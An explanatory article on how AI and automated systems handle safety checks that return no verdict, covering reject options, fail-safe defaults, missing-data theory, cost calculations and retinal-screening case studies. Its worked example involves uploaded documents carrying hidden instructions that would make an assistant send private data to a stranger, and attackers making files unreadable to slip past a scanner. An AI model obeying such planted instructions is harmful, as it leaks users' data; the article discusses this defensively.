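# What AI systems should do when a safety check cannot be computed

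## What does it mean that a safety check cannot be computed?

A safety check is a test whose result decides whether an AI system may answer a question, carry out an action or be released. This result, called the verdict, can be a word such as "safe" or "unsafe", or a number that a program compares with a threshold. Chatbot operators run many of these checks through guardrails, which are separate filters or models that examine an AI model's inputs and outputs. Driverless cars need checks before they change lanes, and AI companies run them on a whole model before releasing it.

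When a safety check cannot be computed, the system has a missing verdict, meaning it required a check and got no valid result, whatever the cause. For example, a photograph may arrive damaged, a sensor may drop out, or the server that hosts the filter may crash. The system can then withhold its answer, use a preset value in place of the missing result, or decide without it.

### One check from start to finish

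A website that blocks violent photographs might check each uploaded file as follows. The server decodes the file, turning its bytes into a grid of pixels, and passes the pixels to a model trained to recognise violence. The model returns a score between 0 (certainly harmless) and 1 (certainly violent). Code then compares the score with a threshold, say 0.5, and the website publishes the photograph or blocks it.

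The chain can break at every link:

- No input arrives. The upload stops halfway, or the form comes in with the file missing.
- The file is corrupt, or in a format that the software cannot handle. Singh, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Fusion Under Component Failure*, count decode errors and unsupported colour profiles among the routine troubles of the detector they built for AI-generated images.
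- The reply comes late. The model works out a score, but the website has already stopped waiting for it.
- The result is malformed. Instead of a score the model returns "not a number", the marker that computers use for the outcome of an undefined calculation. Singh and colleagues saw one of their detectors do this for every image on one type of Apple hardware, although the images were sound.
- The checker is down, and nothing comes back at all.

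A safety check cannot be computed if an input it requires is unreadable, meaning absent, corrupt, late, malformed or outside what the checker can process. It also cannot be computed if the checker crashes, even when the input is fine. These failures require different fixes, because asking the user for another copy may fix a corrupt file but won't help with a crashed server.

Coverage is the share of cases in which the check returned a valid verdict. If the filter scores 9,700 of 10,000 uploaded photographs, its coverage is 97 per cent, and an accuracy figure calculated from those 9,700 leaves out the other 300. Laboratory tests seldom reveal this gap because, as Singh and colleagues point out, benchmarks for image detectors assume that every detector returns a score for every image.

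### Withholding, default values and forced decisions

Withholding means not releasing the answer or not carrying out the action. Wimbledon replaced its human line judges with cameras and software in 2025. In June 2026 the software stopped working during the qualifying tournament, and the organisers halted play on every court until they had fixed it, according to *Joonekohtunike süsteemi rike peatas Wimbledoni kvalifikatsioonimängud*, a report by the Estonian public broadcaster ERR. During the halt, no player lost a point to a bad call, but no one could play either.

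A default value is a preset or estimated value that replaces one the system could not read. For example, an energy company that cannot reach a customer's meter sends a bill based on an estimate. The photograph filter might enter a score of 0 whenever decoding fails, which Singh and colleagues describe as the usual handling for image detectors. But on the filter's scale, 0 already means "certainly harmless".

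In a forced decision, the system must choose from a fixed set of options that does not include "cannot tell". A football referee whose view was blocked must still give the goal or refuse it. A model is in the same position when it is given a blank grey photograph and the program accepts only "violent" or "harmless" as an answer.

Engineers also say that a system fails closed if it blocks things when the check does not run, and fails open if it lets them through. The halted qualifying matches were a case of failing closed. The opposite happened at Wimbledon a year earlier, when someone accidentally switched off the line-calling system during one of Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova's matches. A ball landed out, no call came, and officials had to replay the point, as EssentiallySports' *US Open Admits Protocol Error After Electronic Line-Call Blunder* recounts. In electronic line calling, the loudspeaker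 announces only "Out", as SUPER.TENNIS's *Nobody Shouts OUT Anymore* describes at the US Open. Players therefore take silence to mean that the ball was in, even though the system is also silent when it is off.

Failing open can be the safer choice. For example, a fire door that unlocks in a power cut fails open so that the people inside can get out.

Withholding always fails closed. A default value can fail open or closed, depending on which value the programmer picked, and a forced decision may fail open for one photograph and closed for the next. Sometimes nobody chose the outcome. Suppose the filter's code reads "block if the score is 0.5 or more". For every real score, this does the same as "publish only if the score is below 0.5". But computers treat any such comparison with "not a number" as false, so when the score is "not a number", the first version publishes the photograph and the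 second blocks it.

### Missing and uncertain verdicts

A score of 0.52 and an error message may both leave the website unsure what to do with a photograph, but only the score is evidence about the photograph itself. The model computed it from the pixels and placed the photograph close to the threshold. The error message is evidence about the file or the software, and the photograph could show a wedding or a murder. Singh and colleagues make the same distinction between a classifier declining a doubtful item, which gives information about the item, and their own detectors' failures, which gave information about the pipeline.

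An uncertain score and a missing score need different remedies. A human reviewer can look at the photograph that scored 0.52 and will often settle the matter. The operator can also widen or narrow the band of scores that go to review. Neither step helps if there is no score and the reviewer cannot open the file. A second attempt, a fresh copy of the file or another checker can help in that case.

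A wrong result is also different from a check that cannot be computed. According to EssentiallySports, the line-calling system at the 2026 US Open malfunctioned and called a shot by Anna Kalinskaya out when it had landed in. Because the check had returned a result, the system did not flag the point for review.

Medical researchers meet the same problem when they measure how good a diagnostic test is. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, a review of methods, describes a six-cell table that shows whether the test came out positive, negative or inconclusive and whether the patient had the disease. One proposal in the review keeps valid inconclusive results in that table and puts invalid results and missing values in a separate one. Most of the articles that the reviewers found on inconclusive results treated them as one group.

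In practice, it can be hard to tell a check that could not be computed from one that returned an uncertain result. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of models that can decline to predict, separates two grounds for declining. In ambiguity rejection, the model cannot reliably tell the classes apart, for instance because they overlap. In novelty rejection, the item is too unlike the training data, and the survey lists a broken sensor as one possible cause. A camera with a cracked lens still sends a file that decodes, and the model still scores it. The equipment fault then shows up as doubt about the case, or not at all if the model gives the smeared image a confident score. This report therefore counts a check as computed if it returned a valid result, even if the verdict is poor.

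The distinction also blurs in the other direction, because an error can carry information about the case. Someone who wants to get a violent picture past the filter may damage the file on purpose. In an innocent example from *Diagnostic Accuracy of Clinical Tests Assessing Ligamentous Injury*, a review of physical tests for ankle injuries, some patients could not undergo the test because the ankle was too painful or swollen. The review counted these patients as injured by default, because a clinician would suspect an injury all the more. Informative missingness means that harmful inputs are more likely, or less likely, than harmless ones to be unreadable.

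### Abstaining and withholding

A checker abstains when it returns no verdict and reports that it has none. Abstaining is easy to confuse with withholding, which the whole system does. Many designs link the two, but abstaining does not by itself cause the system to withhold.

Hendrickx and colleagues define a model with a reject option as a function *m*. For an item *x*, it returns either the ordinary prediction *h(x)* or the symbol ∅, which means rejection. Whether the photograph goes up on the website after a rejection depends on the code that receives the ∅, not on the definition of *m*.

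Access control, the part of computing that decides who may open which file, makes the division explicit. In a draft standard from OASIS, an industry standards body, one component evaluates the rules and returns one of four answers: Permit, Deny, Indeterminate or NotApplicable. Another component acts on the answer. According to a 2011 message in the OASIS archives, if the answer is Indeterminate, a "deny biased" component refuses access and a "permit biased" one grants it. The behaviour of the plain "base" version is undefined, which leaves the choice to whoever writes the software.

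Doing nothing is also one of the possible actions, and its effect depends on what was already happening. If a filter returns no verdict on a photograph, the photograph stays up on a website that publishes at once and removes violent images afterwards, but stays unpublished on a website that holds every photograph until the filter clears it. A car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour that receives no new command continues at that speed.

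Someone also has to deal with whatever a system withholds. In Tungsten Automation's *Reject documents in Thin Client Verification*, a manual for document-reading software, a clerk can reject a page with a smudged image or random text in the date field. When the batch is closed, all of it goes to quality control. Tungsten advises clerks to reject a document only when they have no other option.

### Where the ideas come from

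Three lines of work supply most of the concepts, and none of them began with AI safety.

The oldest example concerns machines that read print. C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, studied how a machine should identify characters spoiled by worn printing or electrical noise. His design, described in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (1957), had one channel for each character and "a rejection channel". One of his aims was the lowest possible error rate for a given rate of rejection. *General Character Recognition Issues*, an annotated bibliography from VisionBib, lists the paper as the first to introduce rejection into classification. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) then gave an optimum rule for rejecting and a general relation between errors and rejections.

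*Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound* (Hellman and Raviv, 1970) states the rule for two classes. Hellman and Raviv wanted it because forcing a decision on certain observations can produce a large probability of error. Let *p(x)* be the probability that an item belongs to the first class, given the observation *x*, and let *w(x)* be the larger of *p(x)* and 1 − *p(x)*. The machine rejects an item, meaning it declines to classify it, whenever *w(x)* is below a threshold *t* of at least one half. With *t* = 0.9, it rejects every item for which *p(x)* lies between 0.1 and 0.9. A higher *t* means more rejections and fewer errors, so the best *t* depends on how bad an error is compared with a rejection.

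Hellman and Raviv also show how many rejections to expect at most. If *P(e)* is the error rate when the machine must always decide, and *R(t)* the share of items it rejects, then

*R(t)* ≤ *P(e)* / (1 − *t*).

A machine that errs on 2 per cent of items when it must decide every item will reject no more than 0.02 / 0.1, or 20 per cent, at *t* = 0.9. The rule applies to an uncertain verdict, where the machine has computed a middling *p(x)*. If the page never reached the scanner, there is no *x*, and so no *p(x)* to compare with *t*.

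The second line comes from computer security. In 1975, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder of MIT wrote about how to keep people who share a computer from accessing what isn't theirs. One of their eight design principles was "fail-safe defaults", which they traced to a suggestion by E. Glaser in 1965. It says that a system should refuse access unless a rule grants it, rather than grant access unless a rule forbids it. They argued that this makes mistakes easier to notice. When a rule that grants permission is faulty, it tends to refuse someone, and people find out quickly. A faulty rule that excludes people tends to let someone in, which may go unnoticed in normal use. The filter code that publishes "only if the score is below 0.5" follows this principle because its default is not to publish.

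Saltzer and Schroeder were writing about objects that nobody had considered when making the rules, which is a slightly different case from a checker that has crashed. But their point that wrongful refusals are noticed sooner than wrongful permissions still applies. If a website stops publishing photographs, it will get complaints within the hour, whereas if it publishes them unchecked, it may get none for weeks. They also recognized that refusal can do harm. They listed preventing legitimate use among the violations of security, and they offered their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules.

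The third line is statistical. Donald Rubin wanted to know when a researcher with gaps in a data set may ignore whatever caused them. Rubin (1973) observed in *Missing at Random* that most articles of the time did so. This was attractive in practice because the process behind the gaps is often hard to model, as Little, Rubin and Zangeneh (2017) acknowledge in *Conditions for ignoring the missing-data mechanism in likelihood inferences for parameter subsets*. In *Inference and Missing Data*, Rubin (1976) worked out the weakest general conditions under which ignoring the process always leads to correct inferences. The main one is that the data are "missing at random".

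"Missing at random" has a narrower meaning than it sounds, which *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* explains using a weighing scale. If the battery runs out, the lost readings have nothing to do with the objects, and the data are missing completely at random. If the scale fails more often on soft surfaces, the data are missing at random, provided the researcher has recorded the surface and can assume that failures are random within each surface type. If it fails more often on heavy objects, the data are missing not at random, and the average of the remaining readings will be too low.

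Rubin wanted a sound estimate from a whole data set, whereas a safety check has to judge a single photograph, but his question of whether data are missing at random applies to both. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 uploads are violent, and that the filter cannot read 10 of those 100 and 198 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Of the 208 unreadable files, 10 are violent, or 4.8 per cent, compared with 1 per cent of all uploads. An operator who assumed that files fail at random would therefore estimate the risk among unreadable files at about a fifth of its true level.

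## How can one work out which response costs least?

The right response depends on the cost of each mistake as well as the risk among unreadable files, so an operator who misjudges that risk may still respond correctly. The usual method is to multiply the cost of each mistake by its probability and choose the response with the lowest expected cost, which is the average cost over many such cases.

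Suppose a company runs an AI assistant that reads documents that customers upload. One document in 1,000 contains hidden instructions that would make the assistant send private data to a stranger. A scanner checks each document first. If the scanner fails to return a result, the company can release the document to the assistant anyway or withhold it.

### Releasing or withholding

The calculation needs three quantities:

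- *q* is the probability that a document is harmful, given that its verdict is missing.
- *H* is the cost of releasing a harmful document, here 500.
- *B* is the cost of withholding a harmless one, here 1. All other costs are multiples of this inconvenience to one customer.

Releasing a document costs *H* if it is harmful and nothing otherwise, which averages *qH*. Withholding it costs *B* if it is harmless and nothing otherwise, which averages (1 − *q*)*B*. The two are equal when *qH* = (1 − *q*)*B*, and solving for *q* gives

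*q* = *B* / (*B* + *H*).

Withholding is the better choice when the probability that a document is harmful is above this value. In the example the value is 1/501, or about 0.2 per cent, so the company should withhold even a document with a 0.3 per cent chance of being harmful.

If the scanner fails at random, the unread documents are no more dangerous than the rest, and *q* is 0.1 per cent. Releasing them then costs 0.5 per document and withholding them about 1.0, so the company should release them.

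The same calculation covers default values and forced guesses. A default of "safe" has the cost of releasing every unread document, and a default of "unsafe" has the cost of withholding every one. A model that has to guess without any evidence releases some documents and withholds others. Its average cost therefore lies between those of the two defaults, so guessing never costs less than the better default.

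### Adding human review

The company could also pay someone to review the document, at a cost *R* of 0.7. If the reviewer is always right, this cost doesn't depend on *q*. Review is then cheaper than releasing when *q* is above *R*/*H*, or 0.14 per cent, and cheaper than withholding when *q* is below 1 − *R*/*B*, or 30 per cent. When failures are random, releasing still costs least, at 0.5.

Under a version of Chow's rule, a model should decline to predict when the expected cost of its best prediction exceeds the cost of declining (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021, *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*). Here, the company should send a document to review when the smaller of *qH* and (1 − *q*)*B* exceeds *R*. If both kinds of error cost 1, this is Chow's rule for two classes, with the threshold *t* equal to 1 − *R*.

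Review is never worthwhile if it costs more than *HB*/(*H* + *B*), which is 0.998 in the example. This is the largest value that the smaller of *qH* and (1 − *q*)*B* can take, and it occurs where the two are equal. If both errors cost 1, the limit is one half. *Consistent Algorithms for Multiclass Classification with a Reject Option* (2015) gives the same limit for two classes, where abstaining is never optimal if it costs more than half as much as an error.

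Without a reading of each document, the company must use one *q* for all unread documents, or a separate *q* for each group it can identify by file type or sender.

### Why the scanner failed

Now suppose that the scanner fails on 20 per cent of harmful documents and 1 per cent of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 uploads, 100 are harmful, and the scanner cannot read 20 of those. It also cannot read 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Of the 1,019 unread documents, 20 are harmful, so *q* is about 2 per cent. Releasing now costs about 9.8 per document, withholding about 0.98 and review 0.7. Releasing previously cost the least but now costs by far the most, although the scanner still reads almost 99 per cent of uploads.

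*Missing data*, Carpenter and Smuk's guide for medical researchers, defines Rubin's three kinds of missingness by what makes a value more likely to be missing. For the scanner, the missing value is whether the document is harmful. The company also knows every document's file type.

- If a crash stops all scanning for ten minutes, the data are missing completely at random, and *q* is the same as for all uploads, 0.1 per cent.
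- If the data are missing at random, failure may depend on file type, but within each type the scanner fails equally often on harmful and harmless documents. Suppose it fails on half of all documents in an old word-processor format and on no others. If 40 of the harmful documents and 1,998 of the harmless ones are in that format, it fails on 20 and 999, as before. But it also reads the other 20 and 999, so the company can learn from them that about 2 per cent of documents in this format are harmful.
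- If the data are missing not at random, harmful documents fail more often even within a file type, perhaps because the trick that hides the instructions also crashes the scanner. The failures could again number 20 and 999, but now the readable documents are misleading. The scanner finds 80 harmful documents among the 98,981 that it reads, or 0.08 per cent, and the true *q* is 24 times as high.

If data are missing at random, documents that match on the recorded facts are equally likely to be harmful whether or not the scanner read them, as Carpenter and Smuk explain. The company can then estimate *q* from the documents it has read.

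For Bayesian inference, which updates a prior belief using data, Rubin added another condition for ignoring why data are missing. The parameters of the process that causes the gaps must be "distinct" from those of the data. Roughly, the scanner's failure rate must not indicate how common harmful documents are. A sudden rise in failures during an attack would break this condition.

The company can partly check which case applies. If failures are more common in one file type, they are not completely random. But to tell the second case from the third, the company would have to know which of the unread documents are harmful, and Carpenter and Smuk conclude that data alone can never distinguish the two. Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013) note in *What Is Meant by “Missing at Random”?* that writers have also used the term "missing at random" inconsistently. An engineer who reports that a scanner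 "fails at random" should therefore say which of the first two cases they mean.

### When reviewers are scarce or make mistakes

Review costs least for the 1,019 unread documents only if the company has enough reviewers to read them. If it has enough staff to review only 400, it should withhold the other 619, because withholding costs the least after review.

If the company can tell riskier documents from safer ones, it saves most by reviewing those that would cost about the same to release as to withhold. It can withhold the riskiest documents without review. A document with a *q* of 0.2 per cent costs about 1.0 whether the company releases or withholds it, so reviewing it saves about 0.3. A document with a *q* of 20 per cent costs 0.8 to withhold, so reviewing it saves only 0.1.

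Franc and colleagues prove a general version of this. If a model may hand over only a fixed share of cases, it should hand over those in which even its best decision has the highest expected cost. It can choose at random among cases that tie at the cut-off. Fixing the share also helps when the cost of a review is hard to state, such as when the company counts reviews in hours and leaks in lost customers. But the company still has to compare *H* with *B*.

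Reviewers also make mistakes. If they miss a share *m* of harmful documents, review costs *R* + *qmH*. At a *q* of 2 per cent, review that misses 1 in 10 harmful documents costs about 1.7 per document, which is more than withholding. Review costs less than withholding only if reviewers miss fewer than about 3 in 100 harmful documents. If the reviewer cannot open the file either, the company has spent 0.7 on review and still has to choose between releasing and withholding.

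### When only part of the input is missing

Suppose the scanner can read a document's text but cannot determine whether the document contains a script, a small program that runs when the file is opened. Among recorded documents with similar text, 10 per cent contain a script. Of those, 1 per cent are harmful, compared with 0.02 per cent of those without a script.

A classifier can average over the feature it could not read. It works out the probability of harm for each possible value and weights it by how common that value is:

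*q* = 0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 0.02% = 0.118%.

At this *q*, releasing costs 0.59, which is less than a review. But the weights come from readable documents, so the method works only if the data are missing at random. If scripts tend to cause the failure, 10 per cent is too low an estimate of how many affected documents contain one. Review costs less once that share exceeds about 12 per cent.

It also helps to ask whether the missing feature could change the decision. *Algorithms and Applications for the Same-Decision Probability* (Chen, Choi and Darwiche, 2014) measures this as the probability that a decision would stay the same if the unread values became known. In one example, four sensors watch for an intruder, and the system acts when the probability of an intrusion exceeds 55 per cent. If the two weaker sensors report an intruder, the probability is 60 per cent, but there is a 47 per cent chance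 that reading the other two would reverse the decision. If the two stronger sensors report an intruder, the probability is 74 per cent, and no reading from the weaker pair could reverse the decision.

A decision can be unstable even when the probability is well above the threshold. Chen and colleagues changed the sensors' reliability and set the threshold at 50 per cent. In one version, the probability of an intrusion was 77.5 per cent, and the decision had a 78 per cent chance of surviving the remaining readings. In another, the probability was only 59.9 per cent, but the decision was certain to survive. The threshold can also change, because it depends on estimated costs. *Same-Decision Probability* (Renooij, 2018) examines how robust the measure is to such changes.

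In the script example, the same-decision probability is 90 per cent, because the company would still release the 90 per cent of documents without scripts, and send the rest to review, if it could read the missing part. This measure leaves out how much a wrong decision costs. Releasing every document costs an average of 0.59 per document, and 0.5 of that comes from the 10 per cent with scripts. If the company knew which documents had scripts, it would review those and release the rest, and the average cost would fall to 0.16. A second attempt to read the missing part is therefore worth up to the difference, 0.43 per document.

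A stricter test is whether any value of the missing feature, however unlikely, could change the prediction. *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (2026) uses the term "abductive explanation" for a minimal set of features that guarantees a model's prediction whatever values the other features take. If the features the scanner has read include such a set, the missing feature cannot change the prediction, so the scanner can return a verdict as usual.

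A classifier can refuse to predict when a missing feature could matter. Sadhukhan, Palit and Sengupta illustrate this with handwritten digits in *Reconnoitering the class distinguishing abilities of the features, to know them better* (2022). Without the top right quarter of the image, a 1 and a 7 look much the same, but a 5 and a 6 are still easy to tell apart. They trained one classifier on all the features and another for each feature, with that feature left out. They then compared the classifiers to score how much each feature helped to separate each pair of classes. When a feature was missing, the classifier predicted only if it preferred the most likely class to the second most likely by more than that feature's score for the pair.

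Sadhukhan and colleagues reported results on several data sets, including records of pregnant women in Bangladesh. On these, the classifier was more accurate in the cases it decided than it would have been in those it refused, which supports refusing when the missing feature matters. But they created the gaps by removing one feature at a time from complete test records. A record's class had no influence on whether a value was missing, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would work if harmful cases were more likely to have missing values.

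### When nobody knows *q*

The weakest point of the cost rule is *q*, because the company learns which documents are harmful by scanning them, and it has not scanned the unread ones.

De Cooman and Zaffalon, in *Updating beliefs with incomplete observations*, show how little one may be able to conclude when the cause of the failures is unknown. In their example, a medical test is always right, and 99 per cent of people are healthy and test negative. One person's result is missing. The probability that this person is healthy is 99 per cent if results go missing at random, zero if only positive results go missing, and 100 per cent if only negative ones do. For someone who knows nothing about how results get lost, it could be anything from zero to 100 per cent. They see no way round this except to find out more about how the test loses results.

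They therefore propose a "conservative updating rule", which takes into account every value the missing feature could have, without weighting them. For the document with the unread script section, this gives a *q* between 0.02 and 1 per cent. Releasing costs least at the lower end and review costs least at the upper end, so the rule does not determine which to choose. *Updating with incomplete observations* (2014) states an assumption behind the rule, that failure is related to harm only through the value of the missing feature. This would be false if, among documents with scripts, the harmful ones crashed the scanner more often.

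The company usually has some information about *q*. Suppose the figure of 1 in 1,000 comes from a month when staff checked every upload by hand. Then 100,000 uploads contain about 100 harmful documents, so at most about 100 of the 1,019 unread ones can be harmful, and *q* is at most about 9.8 per cent. Withholding is better than review only when *q* is above 30 per cent, so as long as reviewers are accurate and available, the choice is between review and release.

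The next step is a sensitivity analysis, which repeats the calculation under different assumptions. Wadekar and Reiter argue in *A Sensitivity Analysis Framework for Quantifying Confidence in Decisions* (2025) that this is prudent because how analysts handle missing data can change the resulting decisions. Sensitivity analyses are not yet routine. Carpenter and Smuk cite a 2004 review in which only 21 per cent of medical trials reported one.

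For the scanner, the assumption to vary is how many times as often it fails on harmful documents as on harmless ones:

| Failure rate on harmful documents, relative to harmless ones | *q* | Release | Withhold | Review | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 0.1% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.70 | Release |
| 2 times | 0.2% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.70 | Review |
| 20 times | 2.0% | 9.8 | 0.98 | 0.70 | Review |
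| 100 times | 9.1% | 45 | 0.91 | 0.70 | Review |
| 500 times | 33% | 167 | 0.67 | 0.70 | Withhold |

Review costs less than releasing when the ratio is above 1.4, and less than withholding when it is below about 428. The company therefore only needs to know whether the scanner fails noticeably more often on harmful documents, not the precise value of *q*.

The company can estimate *q*, the share of unread documents that are harmful, by reviewing a random sample of them. If *q* is 2 per cent, a sample of 200 will contain about 4 harmful documents, which is enough to rule out 0.1 per cent for practical purposes. Showing that *q* is low takes far more work. To be 95 per cent confident that it is below 0.14 per cent, the company would have to review about 2,100 unread documents without finding a harmful one, at a cost of roughly 1,500. The estimate may not last, because attackers who learn that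 the company releases unread documents have a reason to make theirs unreadable.

### Irreversible harm and worst cases

*H* is also a guess, and how much that matters depends on *q*. If failures are random, raising *H* from 500 to just over 700 makes review cost less than release. If the scanner instead fails on 20 per cent of harmful documents and 1 per cent of harmless ones, *H* would have to fall below about 36 for release to cost least.

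An expected cost is an average over many cases, so it suits losses that the company can make up for later. It is less suited to harms that cannot be undone, because a leak that puts the company out of business leaves no later cases to average over. Such a leak can be given a very large but finite *H*. If *H* were infinite, the company would have to withhold every unread document, however small *q* is. It would also have to withhold the documents that scanners pass, because scanners miss some harmful documents and *q* is therefore above zero for those too.

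Another approach is to ignore probabilities and choose the response whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst loss is 500 from releasing and 1 from withholding, so this rule selects withholding regardless of *q*. The rule is attractive when nobody knows *q*, but it selects withholding only because withholding has the milder worst case.

Suppose that 1 harmless document in 10,000 is a hospital's list of drug allergies, and that withholding it costs 2,000. Under the worst-case rule, the company would now release unread documents, because the worst outcome of releasing costs 500 and the worst outcome of withholding costs 2,000. Yet the average cost of withholding a harmless document has risen only from 1 to 1.2. If the scanner fails more often on harmful documents, as in the 2 per cent case, releasing unread documents costs about eight times as much on average as withholding them.

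The company can combine the two approaches by comparing each response's worst average cost over the values of *q* that it considers possible, here from 0 to 9.8 per cent. Releasing could then cost up to 49 per document, withholding up to 1.2 even with the allergy lists included, and review 0.7. On this basis the company should review unread documents while it has reviewers and withhold the rest. De Cooman and Zaffalon use a stricter rule, preferring one action to another only if it does better whatever caused the failure. They would remain undecided between releasing and withholding, because releasing costs less if *q* is close to zero. Even if a person stays undecided while looking for more information, the software has to do something with the document in the meantime.

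## When is withholding the safer response, and when does it do harm?

In the scanner example, withholding a harmless document always counted as one unit of harm, no matter how many documents the company held back or who was waiting for them. In practice, the harm depends on what happens next. A customer may upload a second copy within a minute, but a patient whose test gave no result may have to travel to another hospital.

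### The case for withholding

As Saltzer and Schroeder argued, people notice wrongful refusals quickly. Users can often fix the problem themselves, for example by saving a refused document in another format. The company can also reverse a refusal by releasing the document an hour later, but it cannot take back private data that the assistant has sent to a stranger.

These advantages matter most when users cannot tell a wrong answer from a right one. *Never the Number* (Wu, 2026) describes a system for such users that Wu worked on at Apple between 2021 and 2024. Sales staff typed questions in ordinary language, such as how many phones the shops in one city had sold the day before, and the system looked up the figure in a database. The staff could not read SQL, the language for querying databases, so they could not check where a figure came from.

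A language model can turn such a question into SQL. If it picks the wrong table or adds up the wrong column, the database may still return a plausible number. Wu gives the example of a system that is right 85 per cent of the time but cannot indicate which answers are right. A sales manager who uses it no longer waits two days for an analyst, but has reason to doubt every figure.

Wu's team therefore used language models only to help interpret the question and to word the reply. The system worked as follows:

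1. It picked out the details that the user had given, such as the product, the city and the date, and asked for any that were missing.
2. It compared these details with a few thousand question templates, each already linked to the right table and columns.
3. If a template fitted, the system restated the question in plain words and asked the user to confirm it.
4. Ordinary code turned the confirmed question into SQL, and the database calculated the figure.

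If no template fitted, the system gave no figure and suggested the nearest questions that it could answer.

Some questions look clear but have no correct answer. In Wu's example, a shop can belong to both the "premium-tier" and the "standard authorized" class, and a user asks for the sales of both classes in one city. Adding the two totals would count some shops twice. Wu's system flagged the overlap and prompted the user to choose one class. A model that writes its own SQL would have returned a number, and the user could not have seen whether it counted shops twice.

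Wu calls this approach "structural abstention". The more common "statistical abstention" produces an answer and then estimates whether to trust it, much as Chow's character reader rejected a character when its best guess was too uncertain. Wu's system needs no such estimate because it cannot express a question that fits no template. Finding that no template fits is a computed result rather than a missing verdict, but in either case the system can decline or return something anyway.

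The design does not remove every silent error. If a template's author linked it to the wrong column, the system returns a wrong figure every time someone uses that template. Users may also confirm a question without reading it properly.

### Why a different system replaced it

The system declined every question that no one had written a template for, and its confirmation step slowed down users who already knew what they wanted. Wu recommends the design only if users take the answers as fact, the same kinds of question keep coming up, and a wrong answer does more harm than a refusal. An analyst who reads SQL and is investigating something unusual would be better off with a model that attempts every question, because she can check its work.

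Wu's team also built two alternatives that let a language model write the SQL. The first was a model trained on questions and queries collected by the original system. It did reasonably well on common questions, but nothing distinguished its wrong answers from its right ones, and the team never deployed it. The second was an agent, a language model that can use software tools. It looked up the exact shop and date, wrote the query, ran it and summarised the result. The agent was slower and could handle the same question differently on different days, but the product began moving to it towards the end of Wu's time there, after the team had reduced the delays.

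Wu argues that this change supports the original design, because the agent still left the arithmetic to the database and kept a record of the tools it used. But the change removed the visible refusal, which was the main reason for the original design. Wu's own comparison lists the agent's typical failure as a "fluent wrong answer", the same as for the model the team rejected. In the same comparison, the agent has the broadest coverage of the three systems, although Wu denies this in the conclusion. Answering more questions may therefore have been a bigger reason for the change than Wu allows.

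There is also little evidence for the design. Wu published no figures on accuracy or use, and the team never recorded how often the system answered, asked for more details or declined. Wu acknowledges that nobody has tested the central claim that visible failures are better than fluent wrong answers. A test would give the same questions to users of both kinds of system and count how many errors they noticed.

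### Eye screening in Thailand

When a system withholds a sales figure, the manager can ask an analyst, but a refusal in medical screening can be much harder on the person who receives it.

Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and the damage can cause blindness. Clinics screen for this damage by photographing the retina. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, studied a Google system that examined these photographs in eleven Thai clinics. They observed the nurses at work and interviewed them.

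Before the system arrived, a nurse assessed each photograph and then sent it to an ophthalmologist for review. Beede and colleagues report that nurses differed in how well they could recognise the disease. According to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*, patients could wait up to ten weeks for a confirmed result, and Google intended its system to provide one in ten minutes.

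To protect accuracy, the system rejected photographs below a set level of quality. It rejected more than a fifth of all the photographs taken in the clinics. Google had trained the model on high-quality scans, but the nurses were photographing dozens of patients as fast as they could, often in poor light. Beede and colleagues describe a tension between the image quality the model required and what clinics with few resources could supply.

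Staff told patients with rejected photographs to see a specialist elsewhere. In NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI*, Emma Beede of Google Health says that social and environmental factors affected the model's performance, the nurses' work and the patients' experience. Rejecting poor photographs kept the model from making mistakes on them, but patients had to make an extra visit. They could do little to fix the problem, since a second photograph in the same dim room might well have been no better.

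The clinics could instead have sent the rejected photograph to an ophthalmologist, as they had done before, and the patient would have lost only the quick result. Referring the patient for an in-person exam makes sense if no one can read the photograph, but a photograph too poor for the software may still be good enough for a doctor.

### How later screening systems handle unreadable photographs

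Google's system was new when Beede and colleagues studied it, and it has since been used much more widely. Google's *5 myths about medical AI, debunked* reports that the system, called ARDA, has screened more than 200,000 patients.

*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* describes a larger Thai trial, run from December 2018 to March 2020, in which retina specialists also reviewed every photograph as a safety measure. The trial referred 31.5 per cent of its 7,651 patients for eye disease, poor vision or unreadable photographs. Having specialists review everything is safe, but it takes up the specialists' time, which the software is meant to save.

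ARDA continued to reject many photographs. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* compared it with human graders on photographs of 4,537 patients from 45 sites. ARDA could not grade the photographs of 947 patients (20.9 per cent) for diabetic retinopathy, and the human graders could not grade those of 596 (13.1 per cent). So the humans could grade the photographs of at least 351 of the patients ARDA rejected, more than a third. Sending rejected photographs to a human grader first would have spared those patients a trip.

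The share of unreadable photographs varies widely among other systems. *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence for Diabetic Retinopathy*, a review of earlier research, found that between 3 and 24 per cent of photographs were unreadable in several studies. In another study, the software rejected 36 per cent of photographs, while an ophthalmologist rejected 16 per cent. Using the software there increased referrals by 72 per cent.

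Software can also reject too few photographs. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* describes a system at a health centre in Moga, India, that accepted 682 of 686 eyes as readable. Human graders considered 50 of the 686 unreadable, so the system accepted at least 46 eyes that the graders considered unreadable. A clinic that looked only at coverage would have preferred this system to ARDA.

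Of those 50 eyes, 21 had a cataract, a clouding of the lens that can spoil a photograph of the retina. This is informative missingness, because the condition that makes the photograph unreadable also needs a doctor's attention. Referring these patients is useful even if their retinas are healthy. A patient whose photograph is unreadable only because the room was dark gains much less from a referral, so it helps to record why each photograph failed.

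Coverage also depends on which photographs the software requires. *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data* compared two systems, IDx-DR and RetCAD. IDx-DR requires two photographs of each eye, which is a problem for patients with only one eye. RetCAD accepts one to eight photographs per eye and can analyse a single eye. Missing photographs prevented IDx-DR from analysing 7.8 per cent of patients and RetCAD from analysing 5.7 per cent.

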